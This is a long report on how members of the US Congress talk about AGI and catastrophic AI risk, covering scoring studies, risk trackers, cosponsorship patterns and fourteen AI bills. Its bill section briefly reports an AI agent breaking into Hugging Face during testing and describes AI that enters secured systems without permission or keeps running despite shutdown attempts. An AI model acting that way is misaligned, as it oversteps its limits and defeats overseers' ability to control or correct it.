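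Averaging reduces random variation between runs, but it also hides the model's uncertainty, since a member whom GPT-4o consistently rated as moderately worried would also get 66. If the model is biased and tends to give higher scores to the way one party talks, that party's scores will be too high on every run, and averaging won't correct them.

The plot of AGI scores showed no obvious partisan split, and Roe counted roughly 20 members who took AGI seriously. The plot of existential-risk scores looked mostly like noise, but most of the members at the top were Democrats. The scoring instructions may have contributed to this, because they described the most worried politician as someone who thinks AI is a risk "to humanity", not only to the United States. Roe wanted to keep fears about China out of the score, but the wording also lowers the scores of members who describe a catastrophe as a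 national security threat. A Republican who calls an AI-made pandemic a threat to America could score lower than a Democrat who calls it a threat to humanity.

The China score measures how exclusively members talk about China, not how much they care about it. A member got 0 for not mentioning China or for treating it as irrelevant, 50 for citing it as one motive among several, and 100 for citing it as the only motive and treating the race as a serious concern. A member who feared both China and human extinction would get about 50, as would Bernie Sanders for his February 2026 speech, in which he brought up China to argue against racing it. Roe found that most members who discuss AI have China in mind. Roe also found that the most conservative members were more likely than the most progressive to talk only about China, which partly reflects the other concerns that conservatives don't mention.

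Another reader pointed out that the faint U shape in the plot of existential-risk scores could be an illusion. Suppose Congress had 160 members on the left, 80 in the middle and 160 on the right, and 5 per cent of each group were very worried. The top of the plot would show eight dots on the left, four in the middle and eight on the right, which looks like a U. The unworried members would form a band along the bottom, where the dots would overlap too much for anyone to tell 76 from 152. Roe accepted that this was reasonable and said there was no strong evidence for the U, but still suspected it was real.

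### Twenty-one names

The post lists the members Roe considered "AGI-pilled", slang for convinced that AGI is a serious prospect. The 21 names are ten Democrats, ten Republicans and Sanders. If Sanders is counted with the Democrats, with whom he caucuses, the list includes about 4 per cent of each party in Congress. By that measure, taking AGI seriously is rare and not partisan.

Roe also noted whether each of the 21 was "safety-pilled", or worried about the dangers, and qualified some of these labels with words such as "mostly", "somewhat" or "maybe".

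| Worried about safety? | Democrats and Sanders | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Blumenthal, Foster, Krishnamoorthi, Lieu, Sanders, Sherman, Tokuda, Wasserman Schultz | Hawley, Moran |
| Partly or perhaps | Beyer, Murphy | Crenshaw, Rounds |
| No, or not clearly | Slotkin | Burlison, Crawford, Guthrie, Mace, Ricketts, Westerman |

On a strict count, 8 of the 11 members on the Democratic side were worried, compared with 2 of the 10 Republicans, a gap of 53 percentage points. Including partial cases, the counts were 10 of 11 and 4 of 10, a gap of 51 points. The list can therefore be used to argue either side of whether AGI is a partisan subject. Nearly equal numbers from each party have noticed AGI, but most of the Democrats concluded that it was dangerous, while most of the Republicans concluded that America had to get it before China.

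By the strict count, about 3 per cent of everyone on the Democratic side of Congress and 0.7 per cent of all Republicans in Congress are on the list and worried. The gap is only about 2 points, but a Democrat is still roughly four times as likely as a Republican to be in this group.

Chance is an unlikely explanation for the split. If the ten "yes" labels were assigned at random among the 21 names, the Democratic side would get eight or more only about 2 per cent of the time. Technical training doesn't explain the split either. Roe noticed that three of the members strongest on AI safety have a technical background (Bill Foster, Ted Lieu and Don Beyer), and all three are Democrats. Without them, the strict count on the Democratic side is 6 of 8, almost the same proportion as before.

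The labels are a bigger problem. The post labels Bruce Westerman, an Arkansas Republican, "not necessarily" worried because he mostly talks about winning the race. Yet he also said that perhaps "humankind would've been better off if we didn't discover this", which sounds more alarmed than the remark the post quotes from Nathaniel Moran, who wanted investment in overseeing automated AI research. Mike Rounds is labeled "somewhat" worried, though his warning about AI-made pandemics counts as a catastrophic-risk position. Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, got the same label, though he was mainly worried about jobs and spiritual life. Moving Rounds up would make the strict count 8 of 11 against 3 of 10. Reasonable people could relabel several members, and the gap would probably shrink but not disappear.

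Even the finding that awareness is equal between the parties depends on a generous reading of the quotations beside members' names. Only four refer directly to AI at or above human level. Three of those are from Democrats (Raja Krishnamoorthi, Brad Sherman and Jill Tokuda) and one is from a Republican, Pete Ricketts of Nebraska. In his quotation, Eric Burlison of Missouri calls AI "one of the most consequential technology transformations of the century", which someone could say without expecting anything like AGI.

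### Mathur's database

Mathur built her database for NOTUS a few months after Roe's post. She collected public statements and AI bills from as many members as she could and classified the members as critical of AI, positive about it or mixed. She usually classified members as critical if they sponsored a bill for more safeguards, such as the GUARDRAILS Act, which would preserve state regulation of AI. Sceptical statements also counted towards that label, such as a warning about AI and privacy from Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat. She usually classified members as positive if they called for deregulation to advance AI, as Mike Lee, a Utah Republican, did when he wrote in favour of faster permits for AI infrastructure.

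Her total was 256 members, although her party figures (134 Democrats, 118 Republicans and three independents) add up to 255. Nearly 70 per cent of the Republicans were positive about AI and fewer than 15 per cent were critical. Nearly 60 per cent of the Democrats were critical and fewer than 15 per cent were positive. The party gap in criticism was therefore more than 40 percentage points.

Before settling on these numbers, Mathur emailed every member to ask whether they agreed with her label. Ten gave interviews and 38 others sent statements. Anxious communications staff for Democrats also called, texted and wrote to say that "critical" was too simple and that the member they worked for wanted both innovation and protection. In response, Mathur moved about a dozen Democrats out of the critical group. The critical share must have been about 9 points higher before that, at nearly 70 per cent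 of Democrats, which would have made them as lopsided as the Republicans were in the other direction.

Dave Min of California was one of the members she relabelled. She had labelled him critical because of his remark at the April roundtable about "a revolution on our hands". She changed the label to mixed after his office sent a statement that praised AI's "tremendous innovation" and also mentioned safety and jobs. The two statements are compatible, since someone can welcome a technology and fear what it will do to workers. They differ in emphasis, which a database with three categories has to record as a difference in position.

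The only Republican request for a change came from a staffer who said that their boss, whom Mathur had labelled mixed, was very positive about AI. Only one Democrat labelled positive complained. Mathur took these responses to mean that some Democrats are uncomfortable looking wholly anti-AI, which seems right. The pattern also means that her check corrected errors in one direction much more than in the other, because offices write in when a label could hurt them. A Republican wrongly labelled positive had little reason to reply, because the party likes that label.

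### Why the two studies disagree

Mathur asked the broader question, so her critical group includes members with very different worries. Chellie Pingree, a Maine Democrat, talked to NOTUS about constituents losing their jobs. Greg Landsman, an Ohio Democrat, talked about concentrated wealth, the cost of data centres, and chatbots that say dangerous things to children. None of the Democrats Mathur quotes mentions AI escaping control or killing large numbers of people. The party gap she found is mainly about present harms and regulation, and she counts the sponsors of the GUARDRAILS Act as critical because of their position on preemption.

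A member can also score very differently in the two studies. Someone who thinks AGI is close and wants America to build it first would count as "AGI-pilled" in Roe's study and positive in Mathur's. A Democrat who wants strict privacy rules and has never thought about superintelligence would count as critical in Mathur's study and get a low existential-risk score in Roe's. Josh Hawley is unusual among Republicans because he is both forcefully critical of AI and on Roe's list of members worried about its dangers.

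The studies agree more than their headlines suggest. Among members who have taken up AGI, party is a fairly good guide to whether they describe it as a danger or a prize, just as it is a good guide to whether they want more regulation. The findings differ mainly in how many members they cover. Mathur's describes almost half of Congress, while the split on Roe's list depends on 21 people.

### Members who have said nothing

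Roe found no substantial quotations for 151 members, about 28 per cent of Congress, and Mathur could not classify about 52 per cent. Members did not become quieter between January and June, so much of this difference must come from how Roe and Mathur searched and how much material each required. "Silent" therefore means only that a particular search found too little material.

Mathur also classified a larger share of Democrats (about 52 per cent) than of Republicans (about 44 per cent), going by the later House count and the Senate's numbers. She left out roughly 125 Democrats and 153 Republicans. If those members count as neither critical nor positive, about 30 per cent of all Democrats were critical and about 30 per cent of all Republicans were positive. Both parties look much less committed on these figures than on the published ones.

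Including the missing members would be very unlikely to eliminate the difference between the parties, though. About 78 of the Democrats Mathur classified were critical, compared with at most 17 of the Republicans. Even if none of the 125 missing Democrats were critical, about 42 per cent of the missing Republicans would have to be for the parties to be equally critical overall. That is nearly three times the highest rate consistent with her figures for the Republicans she classified. It is hard to see why quiet Republicans would differ that much from talkative ones.

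The results on concern about catastrophe are much more sensitive to missing members because the numbers are so small. On the strict count of Roe's list, six more worried Republicans would give the parties equal rates. The House China committee's 2025 hearing, which Transformer and *Congress Asks Better Questions* both covered, is a useful test of the list's completeness because it took place before Roe's search. Four members clearly raised catastrophic risk there. Roe's list includes both Democrats, Krishnamoorthi and Tokuda, and one of the two Republicans, Moran, but omits the other, Neal Dunn. It also omits Dusty Johnson, the Republican whose position at the hearing was unclear.

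The list also omits two Democrats whose positions at the hearing were unclear, Seth Moulton and Ro Khanna, so a fair recount should include them as well as the Republicans. Adding all four members to the lenient count gives 12 of 13 Democrats and 6 of 12 Republicans, which reduces the gap from 51 points to 42. A more thorough search would therefore probably find a smaller party gap than Roe's list does, but one hearing is weak evidence of how much smaller.

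Members may also choose to stay silent. *Democrats' AI Dilemma* (Mesa, 2026) describes an AI program that a staffer for Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, built to follow Democratic members' posts. In September 2026, a former Anthropic researcher resigned with a public warning about AI. According to the Washington Sun, which first reported on the program, it produced a memo advising Jeffries not to echo the researcher's concerns, given Anthropic's donations to Democrats. Jeffries's office said he had not known about the program and never used its material, so the memo is not evidence of his motives. But a human adviser could easily give the same advice, and a member who followed it would look the same as one who had no opinion.

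Members' public statements may also be insincere. A commenter on *What Washington Says About AGI* who had recently started working in politics warned that a member can profess concern about a problem and then vote against every bill that deals with it. Both databases measure what members are willing to say or put in a bill, which may be more or less than they believe.

### Can a language model score a politician?

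Neither study had a second person independently code the same members. Roe checked every quotation in the post against its source, cross-checked many others and spot-checked the scores. Roe found that invented quotations were very rare, though Claude had made at least one minor mistake, and that the scores looked reasonable but noisy. Roe agreed with a reader that it would be good to have other copies of the model verify the results. Mathur called her own method inherently subjective, and her only outside check was the members' replies.

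The Congressional Research Service has had poor results using language models for a related task, writing summaries of bills. Its director, Karen Donfried, told a House committee in 2026 that it had tried six models over two years on about 1,000 bills, and that fewer than 3 per cent of the summaries met its standards for accuracy, coherence, relevance and objectivity, according to FedScoop's *CRS tried to use AI, but less than 3% of results met*. The figure is weak evidence of how well GPT-4o can score a politician, because one bad sentence can make a summary unfit to publish, while a score of 70 does no harm where a careful reader would give 75. Some of the models tested over those two years must also now be old.

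Chueri and Törnberg's study of parliamentary speeches, a closer task, is more encouraging: the model and a human reader nearly always agreed about which speeches were relevant. But agreement rates overstate how well a scorer does when it is looking for something rare. Suppose two people read the statements of 500 members and each picks 20 as worried about catastrophe, but only 10 names are on both lists. They also agree that 470 members are not worried, so they agree on 480 of 500 members, or 96 per cent. Yet they agree on only a third of the 30 members that at least one of them picked.

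Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, subtracts the agreement that chance alone would produce. If each reader picked 4 per cent of members at random, they would agree 0.04² + 0.96² = 92.3 per cent of the time. Kappa is the improvement over chance divided by the largest improvement possible, so observed agreement of 96 per cent gives a kappa of (96 − 92.3) / (100 − 92.3), or about 0.48, where 1 would be perfect. A study of concern about AI catastrophe could report 96 per cent agreement even if another careful reader would dispute most of the names on its list.

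Small errors matter even more if they fall on one party. A scorer that wrongly labelled 2 per cent of Democrats as worried and made no mistakes about Republicans would add about five Democrats to the list by mistake. That would barely affect a study of whether members mention China, but if the true count of worried members were eight Democrats and two Republicans, it would raise the ratio from 4:1 to more than 6:1.

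The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that offices use AI for news releases and hearing questions as well as speeches, so the model may also be scoring text that a similar model generated. After Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, submitted an amendment summary containing the words "Claude responded", she said that most staff use AI. A member who issues a release takes the position in it, whoever drafted it. But a score that depends on whether the release describes AI as "risky" or "an existential threat" may reflect the chatbot's choice of words.

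### Trackers from late 2026

Both databases predate September 2026, when concern surged and dozens of lawmakers in both parties promoted proposals to regulate AI models, according to Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*. That month, seven House Democrats and three House Republicans wrote to their leaders asking for legislation "before true catastrophes occur". Roe's list included only two of the ten members named in FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails*, Democrats Beyer and Lieu. The three Republicans, Jay Obernolte, Scott Franklin and Brian Fitzpatrick, were not on it.

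A newer tracker, the AI Risk Record, builds on Roe's work. Amram (2026) announced it on 19 November in *Where does Congress stand on x-risk?* and graded members of the next Congress on their statements about existential risk. Forty-two senators and 120 House members, about 30 per cent of Congress, had earned an A or a B for taking catastrophic risk seriously. Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat who had said that frontier models "pose risks for all of humanity today", got an A, and Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, got a B.

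Amram's total is about eight times the roughly 20 members Roe found, but the two studies counted differently. Amram asked about catastrophic risk where Roe's list was about AGI, counted a B as enough, collected posts from X (formerly Twitter), and covered newly elected members as well as current ones. Some of the increase must be real, given how many members spoke up in September, but the two totals can't show how much. The Senate grades are more reliable than the House ones because, after Claude graded everyone, Amram checked nearly every senator and changed a few grades, but had not checked the House as thoroughly.

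Amram's totals alone don't show the gap between the parties. From January 2027, Democrats will have majorities of 56–44 in the Senate and at least 259–173 in the House, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). If both parties' senators were equally concerned, the 42 would be about 24 Democrats and 18 Republicans, but the total would be the same if all 42 were Democrats.

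The election can also raise the number of concerned members without anybody changing their mind. If 30 per cent of Democrats and 10 per cent of Republicans were concerned both before and after the election, the number would rise from about 105 to about 116 because there were more Democrats. Comparisons of 2026 with 2027 can avoid this problem by using rates within each party or by following the members who served in both years.

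Another tracker, DConAI, covers more subjects and charts support over time. Amram, who had approached its creators about merging the projects, thought it had involved less human checking. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) collects lawmakers' own words about the investigations they plan, without scoring them. Readers can judge each quotation for themselves, which avoids the problems of scoring, but the collection features Democrats because they are about to gain the power to issue subpoenas. One entry is a letter about Google from 37 House Democrats. A scorer would have to decide whether to count it as one statement or 37, and should probably treat the signatures like cosponsorships, since most signers did not write the letter.

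### How to do it better

A sound replication would start by searching the same sources for every member over the same dates, so that "silent" meant the same thing for each. Researchers have already done this on a far larger scale for other questions. *Measuring Partisanship and Representation* (2025), a working paper by political scientists in Texas, classified about 4.7 million tweets, 2.4 million Facebook posts and 184,000 email newsletters written by members of Congress between 2009 and 2022. It sorted the messages by purpose, placed each on a left–right scale, and validated the results before using them. The paper found that members' rhetoric became more partisan over the period. A study of AI would therefore need to compare its party gap with the gap on other subjects, because some of the AI gap may reflect how the parties now talk about every subject.

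Gathering the texts can take little effort. According to Mesa, the Jeffries staffer's program went through 114,647 posts in about six weeks. Having people read them takes more work. Two readers who can't see the names or parties should independently code a random sample. It should include members the model rated unconcerned, because checking only those it rated worried would miss someone like Dunn. The researchers should then report the model's errors separately for each party. They should also hide names from the model, because a model that recognises Sanders may score his reputation along with his words.

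The coding should separate questions that both studies combined. Coders could mark members yes, no or "not discussed" on whether they think AI might kill large numbers of people through misuse, whether it might escape human control, whether beating China matters more, and whether the government should restrict developers. Roe's 21 names suggest that Republicans would score higher on misuse than they did on existential risk, and a separate code would test this. Researchers should report results both for members who have spoken and for all members, and should separate statements made before September 2026 from those made after it. Without the earlier statements, researchers would find it hard to tell members who had worried for years from members who started when everyone else did.

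## Who sponsors and cosponsors AI bills

A member who sponsors or cosponsors a bill endorses a specific text, which is firmer evidence of their position than a remark at a hearing. But doing so carries little risk, because few bills come to a vote. Members proposed 365 AI-related bills in the 118th Congress (2023 to 2025), and four passed.

### How a cosponsorship network works

Researchers often study cosponsorship as a network in which each member is a point. *Cosponsorship patterns in the US Senate* (Tai, 2025) builds one from about 88,000 bills proposed between 1975 and 2022, adding a link from the cosponsor to the sponsor each time one senator cosponsored another's bill.

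The same steps work for a single AI bill. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act with Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, on 29 September 2025. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, became a cosponsor on 19 March 2026, according to PolicyRisk, a website that tracks legislation. The bill adds two links to the network, from Blumenthal to Hawley and from Blackburn to Hawley.

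Another way to build the network is to link every pair of members who signed the same bill, which would also connect Blumenthal with Blackburn. A bill with 80 signers adds 79 links by the first method and 3,160 by the second, so a few popular bills can dominate the second network.

Tai then estimated what predicts the number of links from one senator to another. Leaving out the control variables, the model is

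links ~ β₀ + β₁ × (ideological distance) + β₂ × (1 if same party, 0 if not).

The ideology scores come from roll-call votes, which avoids the circularity of using scores based on cosponsorship. Senators have always signed more bills from their own party than ideological distance alone would predict (a positive β₂), and this effect has grown much stronger since the 2010s. Ideological distance used to reduce cosponsorship, but that effect has faded and may have reversed. Tai interprets this to mean that senators now seek signatures from across their own party, as when a moderate Republican joins a very conservative one to show that Republicans are united. A Republican and a Democrat who share an AI bill are therefore working together in a way that was more common in the 1980s.

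No one seems to have published a study of cosponsorship networks for AI bills alone. Tai's study covers bills on every subject, as does the general literature on cosponsorship, including *A Network-Based Measure of Cosponsorship Influence on Bill Passing* (2024), which is about the House, and *How coalition size shapes bill cosponsorship in the U.S. Congress* (Pereira, Preti and colleagues, 2026). An AI-only network would be easy to draw, but it would have very few links for bills on catastrophic risk.

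### Two ways to score a bill

The cross-party share is the percentage of a bill's cosponsors who don't belong to the sponsor's side. It should be compared with a baseline, the average share expected if sponsors recruited cosponsors without regard to party. A Republican senator in the 53–47 Senate has 99 colleagues, 47 of them on the Democratic side, so the baseline is 47 per cent. For a Democratic sponsor it is 53 of 99, or 54 per cent. When Democrats take their 56–44 majority in January 2027, the Republican sponsor's baseline will rise to 57 per cent. A Republican bill with half its cosponsors from the other side would be just above the baseline before the change and below it afterwards, even if senators were equally cooperative in both periods.

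The second measure is the share of each party that has signed, including the sponsor. Hawley's bill shows how differently the two can behave.

| Date | Cosponsors | Cross-party share | Republicans signed | Democratic side signed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 September 2025 | Blumenthal | 100% | 1 of 53 (1.9%) | 1 of 47 (2.1%) |
| 19 March 2026 | Blumenthal, Blackburn | 50% | 2 of 53 (3.8%) | 1 of 47 (2.1%) |

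When the bill had one cosponsor, from the other party, its cross-party share was 100 percent, but that reflected the views of only two senators. The share fell to 50 percent when a second cosponsor, from the sponsor's own party, signed on, even though the bill had gained support and no Democrat had left. Dobson and Lollis's version of the measure counts only original cosponsors, so it would still give the bill a perfect score.

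Even the 50 per cent means very little, because if Hawley had chosen two colleagues at random, he would have ended up with one from each party about half the time. Legisletter's tracker page for the bill, *S. 2938*, still showed only those two cosponsors in June 2026. Only one of the 28 members of the Commerce Committee, which has to consider the bill first, had signed on to it.

Suppose another Republican's bill had 30 Republican and 10 Democratic cosponsors. Its cross-party share would be 25 per cent, well below the baseline and half that of Hawley's bill. But it would have ten times as many Democratic supporters as Hawley's bill and, counting its sponsor, the support of 31 of the 53 Republicans.

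### Who introduced AI bills from 2021 to 2024

The main published study of AI bills by party is "When AI Meets AI", by Heonuk Ha of the University of Michigan, in *AI and Society*. Ha discussed it on the Niskanen Center's podcast *Making AI policy* (2025). He collected 204 bills from the 117th and 118th Congresses, 113 from the House and 91 from the Senate, using a Brennan Center for Justice list and Congress.gov. Democrats sponsored roughly 70 per cent of them.

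Ha's total covers two Congresses but is smaller than the 365 bills counted for the 118th alone, so the count depends heavily on what qualifies as an AI bill. His criteria included limits on AI's use, required evaluations, oversight, consumer protection and orders for federal agencies to use or study AI. A looser definition would also include defence or health bills that mention AI in one section, which could easily change the balance between the parties.

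The majority party tends to propose more bills, and Democrats held the Senate for all four years and the House for two, which probably explains part of their 70 per cent share. The imbalance is still large, and it fits the idea that Democrats wanted rules for AI sooner than Republicans did. But the figure counts only sponsors, so it doesn't show how many Republicans cosponsored the Democrats' bills.

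Ha ran a topic model on bill summaries of 50 to 100 words and chose to sort the bills into five themes: innovation, government operations and content, research and education, data governance, and healthcare. Democrats leaned towards public welfare, such as education, and Republicans towards national security, defence and reducing risks. None of the themes is loss of control or mass casualties, though as with speeches, the model may have grouped a few bills on catastrophe under a larger theme.

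Ha also measured the tone of each summary by counting words that a dictionary marks as positive or negative. Democratic bills scored as more positive than Republican ones, which seems to contradict the NOTUS finding that Democrats are more critical of AI. Ha suggests this is because Democrats often represent cities, whose voters may have more to gain from the technology. A simpler explanation is that a bill's tone doesn't necessarily reflect its sponsor's opinion of AI.

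Suppose one bill "protects workers and ensures fair, safe and trustworthy AI", and another "counters the threat of hostile AI attacks by funding American models". A sentiment dictionary would probably score the first as positive and the second as negative, even though the first restricts companies and the second gives them money to build more AI. Legislators usually describe a restriction by the good it is meant to do, so a party that writes many restrictions can sound positive about AI, while a party that writes mainly about enemies and weapons will sound negative even if it supports AI.

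Ha acknowledges that the method can miss subtleties, that summaries leave out details of the bills, and that naming the topics is subjective. The count of sponsors is the study's most reliable result. The finding about tone is better evidence of how the parties write than of how they feel about AI.

### Fourteen bills from 2025 and 2026

The next table lists the lead sponsors of prominent bills on each kind of issue. Lead sponsors are the members who introduce a bill in each chamber and any partners who launch it with them, so the table does not include every cosponsor. Most of the names come from the law firm Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), updated on 3 August. Developments from then until 4 December 2026 come from later reports.

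| Bill | Lead sponsors | Main effect | Latest known stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Catastrophic risk** | | | |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act | Hawley (R), Blumenthal (D) | Compulsory federal testing | In committee since September 2025 |
| FRONTIER Act | Obernolte (R), Trahan (D) | Audits, incident reports, emergency suspension | Introduced July 2026; under revision in November |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Lieu (D), Moran (R) | Ability to shut systems down | In committee, November 2026 |
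| Stop Rogue AI Act | Gottheimer (D), Lawler (R) | Security standards for AI agents | Announced September 2026 |
| Klobuchar–Cruz–Thune bill | Klobuchar (D), Cruz (R), Thune (R) | Duty to take reasonable precautions | Under negotiation, September 2026 |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Sanders (I), Casar (D) | Ban on release; pause in development | Introduced September 2026 |
| **Present harm** | | | |
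| GUARD Act | Hawley (R), Blumenthal (D), Moore (R), Foushee (D) | Age checks for chatbots | Introduced, August 2026 |
| CHATBOT Act (Senate) | Cruz (R) | Parental consent for chatbots | Introduced, August 2026 |
| CHATBOT Act (House) | Mullin (D) | No chatbots posing as licensed professionals | Introduced, August 2026 |
| NO FAKES Act | Salazar (R), Coons (D) | Rights over one's voice and likeness | New version introduced in 2026 |
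| AI Civil Rights Act | Clarke (D), Markey (D) | Protection from discrimination by algorithms | Introduced, August 2026 |
| **Competitiveness** | | | |
| GAIN AI Act | Moolenaar (R), Banks (R) | American buyers first in line for advanced chips | Introduced, August 2026 |
| Chip Security Act | Huizenga (R), Foster (D), Cotton (R) | Location checks on exported chips | Proposed for the defence bill, November 2026 |
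| SANDBOX Act | Cruz (R) | Temporary waivers of federal rules | Introduced September 2025 |

Five of the six catastrophic-risk bills have lead sponsors from both parties, compared with two of the five on present harms and one of the three on competitiveness. However, these are all bills that attracted attention, partly because of bipartisan sponsorship where they had it, so a bill on AI catastrophe introduced by a single little-known member would be unlikely to be included.

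The bills in the first group also differ widely in what they would require. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy within 90 days. It would cover systems trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, a threshold aimed at the most advanced models. Developers would have to hand over any material requested for the programme, including the code and the model itself. Anyone who released a covered system without taking part would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. According to Legisletter, developers would have to take part in the tests to release a system, but would not have to pass them. The department would also have to develop options for extreme cases, up to nationalisation, and send Congress a plan for permanent oversight. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

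Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed the FRONTIER Act, which relies on outside auditors. Large developers would have to publish a plan for managing risks, report serious incidents and undergo a yearly audit. The very largest would also need a government-licensed independent body to assess their precautions at least every six months. If the Secretary of Commerce found that a model posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", the department could suspend the model's development or use for 45 days provisionally, and then for 90 days under a final order.

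The FRONTIER Act had five original cosponsors on 23 July 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). By 18 November it had 11, according to *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), an overview by the law firm Crowell & Moring. That is modest growth for a period that included September, when concern about AI surged in Congress. Counting Obernolte, its sponsor, 12 members had signed on, under 3 per cent of the House.

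The bill's sponsors may not stay together. As introduced, it would stop states from adding new obligations on audits, incident reports and disclosure of risks. On 19 November Trahan published an outline that would let states keep stricter laws. Ten days later she had not released the full text, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. The outline would also add rules for recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build more capable AI with little human involvement. Obernolte and Trahan had agreed that the government should be able to stop a dangerous model, but the bill could lose Obernolte, its Republican author, over whether states may also regulate such models.

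The AI Kill Switch Act would cover only AI systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). A company offering the system to others must also have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The Department of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown after an incident, and the penalty for defying an emergency order would be up to $20 million a day.

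Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The breach began in an internal test of an unreleased model, so the bill might not have covered it. The bill excludes incidents during structured testing and systems that a company doesn't offer to outsiders.

Gottheimer and Lawler's Stop Rogue AI Act has the most alarming name after the kill switch bill, but its content is closer to ordinary cybersecurity. It would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology to write standards, including several layers of protection, for organisations that use AI agents. A member could support the bill without believing that AI might cause a catastrophe, so it is the weakest fit in the first group.

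The ban from Sanders and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, goes furthest, barring the release of superintelligence and pausing advanced AI development until a new federal agency exists. According to Crowell & Moring, the bill's criteria for superintelligence include speeding up AI research, entering secured systems without permission and continuing to run when a person tries to shut it down. Superintelligence usually means AI that far exceeds people at most intellectual work, but these criteria could cover much less capable systems.

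Bills introduced in the 119th Congress will expire when it ends on 3 January 2027. Sponsors will have to reintroduce them in the next Congress and sign up cosponsors again.

### A wider count of lead sponsors

Steptoe's tracker gives a broader sample than the 14 bills above, although the firm chooses which bills to include. Its sections on consumer protection and AI developers list 64 bills, counting House and Senate versions of the same bill as one. Of these, 20 have lead sponsors from both parties, 21 only from the Democratic side and 23 only from the Republican side. The next table sorts 46 of the bills by subject. The other 18 deal with copyright, health insurance and other subjects.

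| Subject | Bills | Leads from both parties | Democratic side only | Republicans only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety and security of the most advanced models | 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Fraud and scams | 5 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Labels on AI-made content | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Chatbots, mostly those used by children | 13 | 4 | 3 | 6 |
| Sexual images | 5 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Election deepfakes | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Discrimination and pricing by algorithm | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
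| China and other "countries of concern" | 8 | 1 | 1 | 6 |

Cross-party leads are again more common on bills about advanced models (three of four) than on bills about China (one of eight). With only 12 bills, assigning the four cross-party leads at random would put at least three in the advanced-model group about 7 per cent of the time.

The sharpest differences are among bills on present harms. Seven of the eight bills on fraud and labelling have a lead from each party, while all eight on election deepfakes, discrimination and pricing come from Democrats alone. The average for present harms, about 32 per cent, therefore describes neither group. The parties probably split this way because they already disagreed about civil rights and election rules before AI was involved, but had no such disagreement about phone scams.

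Republicans have stayed away from the AI Civil Rights Act, which would let people sue companies, but a right to sue doesn't by itself deter every Republican. Hawley joined Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, on the AI LEAD Act, which would also let people sue over harm from AI.

Nineteen Republicans, 7 senators and 12 House members, are lead sponsors of the 20 cross-party bills. Republican involvement therefore extends beyond Hawley and a few famous partnerships, though the 19 are only about 7 per cent of Republicans in Congress.

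However, the party of a bill's lead sponsors is a poor guide to how many members would support it. None of the five bills on sexual images has lead sponsors from both parties. Two Republicans led one of them, the Take It Down Act, which passed almost unanimously. Two Democrats led another, the DEFIANCE Act, which would let victims sue the makers of sexual deepfakes. It passed the Republican-controlled Senate in January 2026.

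The China bills may be similar, since Republicans are in the majority and need a partner less. Cosponsors can also come from a party with no lead sponsor. Two Republicans, Obernolte and Chuck Grassley of Iowa, lead the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, and Broadband Breakfast reports that Lieu, a Democrat, cosponsors it. That bill would count as Republican only in the table.

Republicans and Democrats write bills together on fraud, labels and, recently, the most advanced models. They agree on sexual images, and probably on China, more than the lead sponsors' party affiliations suggest. They probably do disagree on elections and discrimination, where those affiliations are consistent with everything else known about the parties.

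### Testing bills and bans

Members of both parties lead the catastrophic-risk bills that would require testing, audits, incident reports or the ability to shut a system down, but the bills that would stop AI development in general come only from the Democratic side.

Sanders appears on two of the latter. Besides the superintelligence ban, he has a bill with Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, to halt the construction of AI data centres. The halt would last until Congress passed laws that, among other things, required the government to review and approve AI products before their release, which amounts to licensing. Ro Khanna, a California Democrat who cosponsored the superintelligence ban, also planned a bill to prohibit models capable of recursive self-improvement until federal safeguards were in place, according to Crowell & Moring.

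The line between testing and licensing is less clear in practice. Under the FRONTIER Act, the government would license the assessors, and developers could release models without permission unless the Secretary of Commerce intervened. Under Hawley and Blumenthal's bill, the Department of Energy would consider whether to recommend licences later. The two senators had already proposed licensing advanced AI in a 2023 outline, so at least one prominent Republican, Hawley, has supported the idea.

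Republicans also sponsor narrower bans. Blake Moore of Utah has a bill to prohibit children's toys that contain AI chatbots. Hawley's would bar American developers from advancing AI in China and stop imports of Chinese AI. No Republican leads a bill to halt American AI development in general, among those that Steptoe and Crowell & Moring describe. A general halt is the kind of ban most likely to let China catch up, which would explain why members who worry about competition avoid it. It would also put the most American companies out of business.

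The bills with sponsors from both parties are therefore the milder ones. This is common in legislation, and the agreement is still substantive. The FRONTIER Act, which would have sounded extreme a few years ago, would let the government stop a company from developing a model, with fines of up to $10 million a day and criminal penalties for wilful violations.

### Signing a bill without fearing catastrophe

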